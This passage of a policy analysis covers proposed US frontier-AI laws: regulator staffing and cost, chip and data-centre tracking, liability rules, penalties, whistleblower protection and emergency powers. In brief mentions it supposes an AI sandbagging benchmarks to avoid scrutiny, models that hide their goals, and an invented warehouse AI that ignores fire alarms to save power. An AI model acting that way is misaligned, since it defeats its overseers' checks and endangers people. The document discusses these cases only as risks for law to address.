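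The office could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. The U.S. Senate text sets no pay ceiling for them, which makes it more flexible than the Center's 150% pay ceiling, and it has no special limits on their past or future work for AI companies. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the office, and most of the standards would be due a year after enactment, which leaves about six months to write them.

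The FRONTIER Act describes its office in much less detail. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Act creates the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. This is probably lawful, because the Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint lower-ranking officers, but senators would lose their chance to question the person who licenses the auditors.

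The post suggests that the odd appointment came from a change of name. The June 2026 discussion draft gave most of these duties to CAISI, under a director chosen by the Secretary. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would have given CAISI statutory authority and funding and made it the government's technical authority on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, has no section on hiring, authorises no money and allows only limited fees.

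The 180-day deadline for the Under Secretary's rules would still apply. The bill requires public notice and comment, which often takes federal agencies a year or more even when they have staff. The post's criticism is convincing, though its author expects the sponsors to add something on the office before the bill passes. The sponsors could start by restoring the $100 million a year from their June draft and borrowing the hiring clause from S. 5616.

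### What the office would cost

The Frontier AI Administration in the Center's 2025 draft would be smaller than the 2024 agency. Besides working on audits and permits, it would have a team of experts to track AI trends and inform other federal agencies. Companies would have to obtain the audits themselves, which would keep much of the expense of examining each model out of the federal budget. The Center published a cost estimate with the draft, and other groups have since estimated what similar government work would cost.

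CAISI operates on about $15 million a year, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the running cost of an enlarged CAISI at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up with secure computing facilities.

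The Cato Institute thought the June draft's $100 million a year would comfortably cover CAISI's forecast costs. That is $16 million more than the Institute for Progress's minimum, but that minimum covers the Action Plan's tasks, not the licensing of auditors. If costs reached the top of the Federation's range, $100 million would not cover the running costs, let alone the setup.

S. 5616 authorised a one-time sum of $50 million. If the bill's 50 flexible hires cost an average of $400,000 a year each, including benefits, they would use it up in two and a half years. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

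Money would not solve every hiring problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from a think tank close to the Trump administration, attributes these problems to slow hiring procedures, low-prestige jobs and uncompetitive pay. It recommends making it easier for people to serve in government without interrupting their private careers. The 2024 draft's rule on industry ties would have barred such people from senior posts.

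### Why the drafts follow the hardware

An agency has to know who can train powerful models before it can regulate those developers. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. If an agency knows that a company has received 20,000 advanced chips but hasn't registered a training plan, it has reason to ask how the company is using them.

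| Text | Rules on chips and data centres | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 draft | Tracking of "high performance" AI hardware, besides the hardware permit | Definition left open |
| 2025 draft | Minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer identity | AI data centres |
| S. 5616 | Reports on large data centres; identity checks by chip sellers and cloud companies | Sites at 10^20 operations per second; foreign customers |
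| Chip Security Act | Checks on whether chips have gone to forbidden destinations | Exported advanced chips |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing among the Under Secretary's required duties | Developers describe how they protect their model weights |

Zvi supported the 2024 draft's hardware tracking but asked which chips it would cover. A list that included ordinary gaming cards would affect millions of people, while one limited to today's best chips would soon be out of date. The 2025 draft would require data centres to find out who is renting their computers, much as banks check customers' identities to prevent money laundering. These checks, often called know-your-customer rules, would make it harder for a terrorist group that couldn't buy the computers to rent them instead.

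### Data centres in S. 5616

The senators behind S. 5616 had earlier proposed federal oversight of frontier hardware, development and deployment in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. Their bill defines a covered data centre as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The figure and much of the wording match President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Owners would have to report only their name and the site's location.

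About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the threshold at their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The bill doesn't specify the precision, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 might be enough. At half its peak speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation training run, the size at which the bill starts to cover a model, in about 23 days. One with 10,000 could do it in under eight months, and its owner would have nothing to report. The threshold would therefore have covered the largest sites but not every site capable of training a covered model.

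Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would also have to follow federal identity standards when dealing with foreign persons. They would collect the customer's name, internet address, real owners and where the customer would use the product, and report suspicious transactions. But the U.S. Senate text counts any company organised under American law as a United States person, so a foreign company could apparently avoid the checks by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware. The Center's 2025 announcement described identity checks as a standard for data centres and did not mention an exception for American customers.

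### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is narrower and aims to stop buyers abroad from diverting American chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill followed a House committee's finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Chip makers would have to report credible signs of diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards. The bill would place no new duties on American companies that keep their chips at home, so it would not give officials the information about domestic training that the Center wanted.

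The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips that allows reliable checks on whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Commerce could choose among several methods, including site inspections, and would need only one. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before a predictable visit. Random or very short-notice inspections would be a simple improvement.

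A location ping would reveal the most. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies with a secret code that proves its identity, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away. If a buyer claims that a chip is in Singapore but it is in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, a server in Singapore can't get a reply in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a poor connection also causes delay, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

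The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

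Foster's account is second-hand and he favours the bill, so it doesn't settle the matter. The committee's text, however, already deals with much of the association's complaint, because it requires only techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and only as far as practicable. A greater danger is that Commerce might choose the weakest option. Newsroom America lists company attestations among the choices, and a smuggler would sign a false one.

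The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

### Training spread over many sites

Robins objected that developers might be able to train a frontier model without gathering many specialised chips. He compared this to SETI, whose volunteers lent their home computers to the search for alien radio signals, and cited a recent Google paper on distributed training. If he was right, a register of large data centres would miss the most worrying projects. Zvi took the objection seriously but expected distributed training to remain very inefficient for some time, and hard to scale up to dangerous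 models.

The difficulty is that chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, and home internet is far too slow for that. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that groups of chips could work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on three continents. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Llama 2, the training took about 6×10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the 2024 draft's threshold.

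If volunteers' gaming cards each contributed 10^13 useful operations per second, about an eighth of what a top card of 2022 could do, it would take about 320,000 cards running day and night to reach 10^26 operations in a year, but only about 3,200 to reach 10^24. Scattered training is therefore a much more serious problem for a law with a low threshold, and Zvi's answer is stronger for S. 5616 than for the Center's 2024 draft.

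A large company can spread its training across sites far more easily. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its leading 2023 model, across several data centres. Under S. 5616, a company could put 30,000 H100s in each of four cities without any site reaching 10^20 operations per second. Running at half speed, the four sites together could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 19 days. Congress could close this gap by adding up all the sites that one company controls. A register of chips by owner would also work, because spreading the chips out doesn't hide who bought them.

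Smuggling is harder to address because a smuggled chip may never appear in the register under its real owner. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. At about $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 training run in about ten weeks.

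## Civil liability, criminal penalties and whistleblowers

In addition to permits, audits and chip registers to prevent harm, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft set rules for when prevention fails. It would let victims sue AI developers on much easier terms than ordinary law allows, let prosecutors charge people who evaded the permit system, and legally protect employees who reported a danger.

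### What a victim could claim

Under ordinary negligence law, a person who sues over an accident has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and so caused a loss. AI developers can contest each of these points. For example, they can argue that they owe no duty to strangers hurt by someone else's use of a model, and that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in training one.

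The draft placed a duty of care on developers, which settled the first argument. It also made them strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even without proof of carelessness. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, because explosives can injure neighbours even when used carefully. Strict liability makes a duty of care largely unnecessary, so the duty was probably a fallback for cases the strict rule didn't cover.

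Those cases would include "bona fide error", or honest mistake, but the draft made an exception for it. Zvi mentions the exception without giving its conditions. Under the federal law on debt collectors, a defendant who pleads bona fide error must show that it made the mistake unintentionally, despite having reasonable procedures to avoid such mistakes. If the Center's exception worked the same way, a careful developer could often escape liability, and the rule would be close to negligence with the burden of proof moved to the developer.

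The draft barred developers from arguing in their defence that a model was open source or that its misalignment was unforeseeable. Barring the second defence greatly narrowed the exception for honest mistakes, because failing to notice that a model has learned the wrong goal is a very natural mistake in AI development.

Joint and several liability let a victim collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. A private right of action let injured people sue under the act, and a public right of action let the government sue too. Courts could also award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional.

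Zvi supported strict liability in principle but thought the Center had set the price "maximally high, at least within the range of sanity". He said he was not a lawyer, but he sensed that the section went too far and that a compromise would be wise.

### A $500 million fire

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the permit example, finishes its model and licenses it to Dunmore, another invented firm, which fine-tunes the model to run warehouses. To save electricity, the system starts ignoring temperature alarms in rooms full of lithium batteries. The batteries catch fire and destroy $500 million of the neighbours' property. A jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to Larkfield and 70% to Dunmore. By then, Larkfield has $600 million in assets and insurance, and Dunmore has $50 million.

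States differ on how defendants share a bill. The table assumes a state where each one pays only its own share.

| | Ordinary negligence law | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the neighbours must prove | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation and loss | Causation and loss |
| What they collect if both firms were careless | $200 million | $500 million |
| What they collect if Larkfield was careful and could not have foreseen the behaviour | $50 million | $500 million, unless the exception for honest mistakes applies |

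In the second row, Larkfield owes $150 million under negligence law and pays it, while Dunmore owes $350 million and pays the $50 million it has. Under the draft, the neighbours can collect all their damages from Larkfield. Larkfield can usually ask Dunmore to reimburse its share, but will get no more than $50 million, so it ends up paying $450 million for 30% of the fault. This is the standard complaint against joint and several liability. The reply is that the neighbours would otherwise have to absorb the $300 million that Dunmore can't pay. The rule also gives Larkfield a reason to check a customer's insurance before licensing a model to it.

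The third row matters more for advanced AI, because a developer will often be able to say truthfully that nobody expected what its system did.

Even under the draft, the neighbours must prove that the system caused the fires. They could probably do so with the warehouse logs. If a terrorist made a virus with help from a model, several textbooks and a trained accomplice, victims would find it much harder to show that the terrorist could not have made it without the model.

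### The economic case and the objections

A developer keeps the profit from releasing a model, while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Liability shifts the cost of that harm to the developer. Suppose a $20 million safety measure would cut the chance of a fire that does $500 million in damage from 10% to 4%. The measure is worth taking because it reduces the expected damage by $30 million. A developer will take it if it expects to pay for all the damage, but not if it expects to pay nothing. No official has to know the measure exists, which is an advantage over permits when the developer understands its system better than any regulator.

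Negligence law gives the same incentive only if a court can later identify the missing measure and tell that it was worth the money. It also leaves the public with the remaining risk. A developer that took the measure would pay nothing if a fire still broke out, although the 4% chance of fire costs the neighbours $20 million on average. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability makes a company weigh this remaining harm when deciding how much of a risky activity to do.

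The Future of Life Institute similarly argued, in its response to a Senate AI roadmap, that reasonable care cannot remove risks that nobody can anticipate. It proposed strict liability for only the most advanced general-purpose systems. For the tier below, courts would presume negligence, but the developer could rebut the presumption. This tiered approach would have addressed much of Zvi's worry about the price in the 2024 draft.

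The most serious objection to relying on liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million. The company would lose money by spending $200 million to halve the risk, although doing so would save the public $5 billion on average. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Liability is weakest for disasters on this scale, which are the ones the Center wrote its bill to address.

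Punitive damages could partly address the risk that a developer will be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award them after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable ones, while the developer can still pay. The draft would have needed to authorize this expressly, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Permits remain the better tool against the largest risks, since officials can refuse one before any harm occurs.

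Another objection is that developers don't collect the full benefit of their products. A model that helps doctors catch a disease early may be worth far more to patients than the developer earns from it, so a developer that has to pay for every error may withhold it. This argument is strongest for common, modest harms, which insurers can price, and much weaker for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

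### Softer and harder versions of the rule

The Center for AI Policy said the liability part of its 2025 draft would close legal loopholes by "articulating a standard of care" and providing clear liability frameworks. In negligence law, a standard of care is what a careful developer would have done, and a developer that met it has a defence. Larkfield could have used that defence in the warehouse case, but it would mostly have been unavailable under the 2024 draft.

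The announcement mentions neither strict liability nor punitive damages. This suggests a milder approach and fits the Center's effort to make the text more acceptable to Republicans. But the Center may not have dropped strict liability, because the 2024 draft included both strict liability and a duty of care.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability by declaring the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Every frontier developer that contributed to a model would be jointly and severally liable, and could recover from the others according to how much each contributed. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

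The bill is narrower than the 2024 draft in other ways. It covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, and only harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Larkfield's fire would meet neither condition. Businesses that only use a frontier model would be exempt, and a developer could not require reimbursement from them by contract. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. This is more lenient than the Center's approach, which allows no open-source defence.

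The open-weight clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, although it does define "frontier AI model". The Institute presumably meant the two terms to be equivalent, but a defendant facing a billion-dollar judgment would contest that. The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), takes a more familiar approach, treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

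### Two Senate bills on who should pay

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Senator Hawley also chose product liability. They filed the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025, the same day as Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act. The bill covers AI systems of any size, and its findings refer to teenagers who died after a chatbot exploited them.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim could win by proving a careless design, an inadequate warning or a broken express promise. The victim could also win by proving that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". This second route is strict liability, but the victim must still prove a defect, a requirement that Zvi doesn't mention in the 2024 draft.

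To claim defective design, a victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Larkfield's neighbours could point to an alarm that the model can't override, but few victims could describe a better way to train a language model. The bill ties this requirement to claims of carelessness, so a lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply to the strict liability claim, though a court might extend it to that claim.

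The bill is much weaker than the Center's draft when one company can't pay. If a developer and a deployer (a business that uses or operates the system) both contributed to the harm, each is liable for the portion its own conduct caused, even though the bill calls them "jointly and severally liable". A deployer can be made to pay for an insolvent developer, but no clause makes a developer pay for an insolvent deployer. In the warehouse case the deployer is the one without money, so the neighbours would again collect only $200 million if Dunmore counts as a deployer.

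In other respects the bill favours victims. Individuals, classes of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive victims' rights, and states could pass stronger laws.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, made the opposite choice in S. 2081, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), filed on 12 June 2025. The bill would give a developer immunity from lawsuits over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing its training data, tests and limits, and update both within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered failure. VentureBeat (2025) called the RISE Act the first stand-alone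 bill to pair a liability shield with a transparency mandate.

If an AI tool misreads a scan, the patient could sue the doctor who relied on it but not a developer that had met the conditions for immunity. The doctor has professional training and usually insurance, and the published documents would help the doctor judge when to trust the tool. But the doctor can't fix a flaw in the model. The developer can, and immunity would give it less reason to do so. The immunity would not cover recklessness, however.

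The RISE Act would have little effect on the disasters that worried the Center. Its shield covers errors, which it defines as false, misleading or incomplete output or a failure to perform a promised task. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent would not be an error under that definition. The shield also applies only when a licensed professional uses the model to serve a client, so it would not cover a terrorist's use. Congress could therefore pass both the RISE Act and strict liability for catastrophes without much conflict.

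By September 2026, Senate leaders were discussing a "duty of care" of their own. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Under the Center's draft, a victim could sue the developer for breaking the duty, but the Reuters report mentions only the secretary. A House Democrat separately floated draft legislation to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

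### Prison terms and fines

The 2024 draft's felonies carried 10 to 25 years in prison. By comparison, the federal law against illegal exports of sensitive technology has a maximum sentence of 20 years and no minimum. The table is based on Zvi's summary and leaves out defying an emergency order, which was also a felony.

| Felony: 10 to 25 years | Misdemeanour: 6 months to a year, plus fines |
|---|---|
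| Training a system after the agency refused a permit | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit |
| Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions | Recklessness about the requirements that leads to a failure |
| Knowingly making a false statement in an application | Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application |
| Fraudulently promising to take safety precautions | Deliberately sabotaging a benchmark score to reduce scrutiny |

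If Larkfield applies for a training permit, is refused and trains anyway, its managers face at least ten years in prison. If it never applies, they apparently face a year at most, so a company that expects a refusal would do better not to apply. A company that knows it needs a permit and avoids applying is just as culpable as one that was refused, although the one that was refused can't claim ignorance of the law. Zvi disliked the incentive and saw no reason for leniency toward someone who knowingly improves a frontier model without a permit, though he thought mere use was different. Making it a felony to knowingly train without a permit would fix the problem, and the misdemeanour could remain for users.

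False applications are also hard to distinguish from misleading ones. Suppose Larkfield ran a dangerous-capability test twice and the model failed the first time. Reporting two passes would be a felony, while leaving out the first test might be only a misdemeanour, although both would deceive the judges equally. Zvi also wanted sabotage of benchmarks to be a felony, and he was right, since a system's score could decide whether it needed permits. Jules Robins likewise objected that some violations with light penalties could turn out to be pivotal.

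On the day the Center launched the draft, cryptocurrency advocate Neeraj Agrawal posted that an AI safety group was trying to create criminal liability for open-source developers, according to FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers* (2024). The proposed crimes were not specific to open source, and most open projects would never have needed a permit. But a volunteer who improved a high-concern open model without one could have committed a misdemeanour. Zvi thought the felony terms were probably acceptable because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or outright defiance.

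The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on fines. Developers that break its transparency, audit or verification rules would owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and prison is possible only for willful defiance of an emergency order. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as very large, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, but less than 1% for a company earning $50 billion a year. A fine set as a share of revenue would affect both more equally.

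According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in would enforce the bill. The summary mentions no private right of action, so the neighbours in the warehouse case would receive nothing from these fines. They could still sue under ordinary state law, which the bill preserves, and in many states a company's breach of a safety statute helps to prove negligence. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences.

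### Protection for whistleblowers

These rules can be enforced only if someone finds out about a violation, and employees often know first. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, so someone who reports a dangerous but legal act may have no protection. The 2024 draft protected people who reported concerns as well as violations, and Zvi briefly approved of the section.

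The gap became public in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

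Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even one that no law forbids. Luskin stresses in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees would need only good faith, not proof that anyone broke the law. A general fear that a company is moving too fast might still be too vague to qualify.

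An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The burden of proof matters because, according to Sayidali and colleagues, almost nobody can prove retaliation. They cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

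A successful employee would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and legal costs. Someone earning $400,000 a year who won after 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. The bill borrows procedures from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to complain. If that deadline also applied, an employee who missed it could lose the right to go to court, even though the bill allows up to six years for court actions. Congress should state the deadline for the first complaint.

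The bill would also void any agreement that waived these rights. Grassley said he proposed it because restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from going to the government (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 2025). Yet a company could still ask departing staff to sign such an agreement, and many would obey it without knowing it was partly void. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes forbidding employers from impeding reports at all, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does in finance. AIWI also wants courts to be able to act on reasonable cause, before the employee has won the case.

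The bill would protect reports to regulators, Congress and managers, but not public warnings. It would not have covered, for example, the X thread in which an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 published his fears (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). AIWI would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Companies would object that public posts can reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, which is a fair reason to keep the exception narrow.

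The Center for AI Policy endorsed Grassley's bill. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, supports the House version.

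## Emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have given the President emergency powers for dangers too urgent for permits, lawsuits or prosecutions. A permit panel would have had 60 days to decide, and a lawsuit can take years. By Zvi's reading, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI, and only Congress could extend it.

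That time limit is strict by American standards. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency also expires after a year, but the President can renew it with a notice. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the President can veto the resolution. The draft would have required both chambers to approve a second year.

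The draft was much looser about what counts as an emergency. Zvi describes no requirement for a written finding or supporting evidence. Presidents have also read "national security" very broadly; in 2018, for example, it was the legal basis for tariffs on Canadian steel.

### What the government could have done

The table applies each power to Larkfield, the invented company from the permit example.

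| Power in the 2024 draft | What it could mean for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Suspend permits | Larkfield must withdraw a model it released lawfully |
| Stop actions related to frontier AI | Larkfield must halt a training run or an internal test |
| Require safety precautions | Larkfield may continue, but must cut the model off from the internet |
| Seize model weights | Officials take the weights, and Larkfield can no longer run the model |
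| Limit access to hardware | The cloud company must stop renting chips to Larkfield |
| Issue a general moratorium | Larkfield and all its rivals must stop |
| Take other measures consistent with the act | Whatever the agency's head deems necessary against an imminent major security risk |

Suspending a permit is an ordinary power for a safety regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and kept it grounded for 20 months without needing a declaration of national emergency.

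Seizure goes much further. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, and a leading model's weights could be worth billions of dollars. The government might not have to pay if it destroyed the weights to avert a danger. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to compensate an oil company for terminals in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese. Zvi mentions no rule on compensation in his account, so the courts would have had to decide.

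A general moratorium would stop companies whose models had shown no fault. It makes sense only if the danger is common to all companies, for example if researchers found that a training method they all use produces models that hide their goals.

The last power covered only imminent dangers and measures "consistent with this statutory scheme", so its scope was less of a problem than the word "deems". A federal law let the head of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he deemed it necessary or advisable, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing his choice, except on constitutional grounds. A court could have applied the same reasoning to a company challenging an emergency order under the draft.

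The draft made ignoring an emergency order a felony, punishable by at least 10 years in prison. Penalties this severe called for more careful drafting. The rulemaking section preserved the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in Zvi's numbering, section 11 covers permit appeals and section 16 contains the emergency powers. A court would probably have understood what the Center meant.

### Unchecked power or a lawful way to stop a system

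In Reason, Neil Chilson called the powers "dictatorial". By his account, the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without action by the President. Once the President declared an emergency, the head could also seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Chilson added that agency employees could face prosecution for willfully refusing their duties under the act, which would discourage officials from refusing even if they doubted that an emergency was real.

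Green-Lowe replied that Chilson's six-month figure was inflated and that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. He ran the group that wrote the draft, so he was probably right about the time limit. But his correction confirms Chilson's main point, that one appointed official could halt an industry without the President. A two-month halt would cost a laboratory with $30 billion in annual revenue about $5 billion. Since a President can sign a declaration within hours, a one-week limit would have been long enough. Green-Lowe's letter did not dispute the seizures, guards or marshals.

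Zvi asked whether the critics would want a President who learned that an AI system posed an imminent threat to ask Congress for a law. He thought the government already had the power in practice to shut down a sufficiently dangerous project, with elections as the democratic check. He disliked states of emergency and accepted that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies, but he disliked it more when a government did the same thing and called it something else. He listed emergency powers among the ideas he was less sure of, and asked for a better one.

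The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on emergency power supports his case for a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A President who shut down an AI laboratory on his own authority could also lose in court, possibly while the danger was still present. If he expected to lose, he might act first and argue about the legality later. One commenter on Zvi's post imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and debating the legality afterwards.

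The need for some emergency powers does not justify every power on the draft's list. Jules Robins thought better safeguards against overreach probably existed, but doubted that any framework could deal with such large unknowns without powers broad enough to abuse. The draft could have kept its powers and required written reasons, a quick hearing and court review by a deadline.

The Center for AI Policy kept emergency powers in its 2025 draft bill. Its page for the draft lists them among the key policies but gives no trigger or time limit. If the Center dropped the training permit, as its announcement suggests, emergency powers would matter more, because officials would have no other obvious way to stop a dangerous training run.

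### The severability clause

Emergency orders would have gone to court quickly, and the Center worried about what would happen if a judge struck down part of the act during a crisis. Many American statutes have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes out one part, but the Center wrote an unusual one.

The severability clause stated that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. If a court found one part unconstitutional, the rest would stay in force unless keeping it would be "counterproductive for the goal of reducing major security risks". Courts would amend the faulty part instead of striking it out.

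Mittelsteadt read the clause as almost literally meaning "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". Zvi had skipped it, assuming it was standard, and he also disliked it on first reading. When he reread it, he concluded that the opening was a statement of purpose. He found the rule on the remaining parts weaker than a normal severability clause, since a court could strike down more of the act if keeping it would make people less safe. He thought every law should handle amendment the way this clause did.

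Zvi's example was the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance because it worked as a tax. If the Court had decided that it was not a tax, he argued, a clause like the Center's would have let the judges turn it into one, and Congress could have changed the law again if it objected. He acknowledged that American courts don't have this power by default.

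Mittelsteadt's version misreads the clause, which expressly kept courts within the Constitution. But the same 2012 case shows how far judges will go in repairing a law. The Court also found that the government could not take away a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme. It barred that one use of the law and, citing an ordinary severability clause, left the rest standing without writing anything new into it.

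Congress can get most of what the Center wanted by writing the substitute provision itself. A 1985 law on budget deficits included a second procedure in case the courts rejected the first. In 1986 the Supreme Court rejected the first, and the second took effect. The Center could have provided, for instance, that if a court forbade the seizure of weights, the company would have to lock them away under federal supervision.

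### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the government stopped an AI model without an emergency statute and, much as Zvi had feared, described the action as something else. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, in April and at first gave it only to selected partners. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with guardrails, in which a different model answered questions about cybersecurity or biology.

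On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing an export control. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company would need permission before any foreign national, wherever they were, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the rule even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers.

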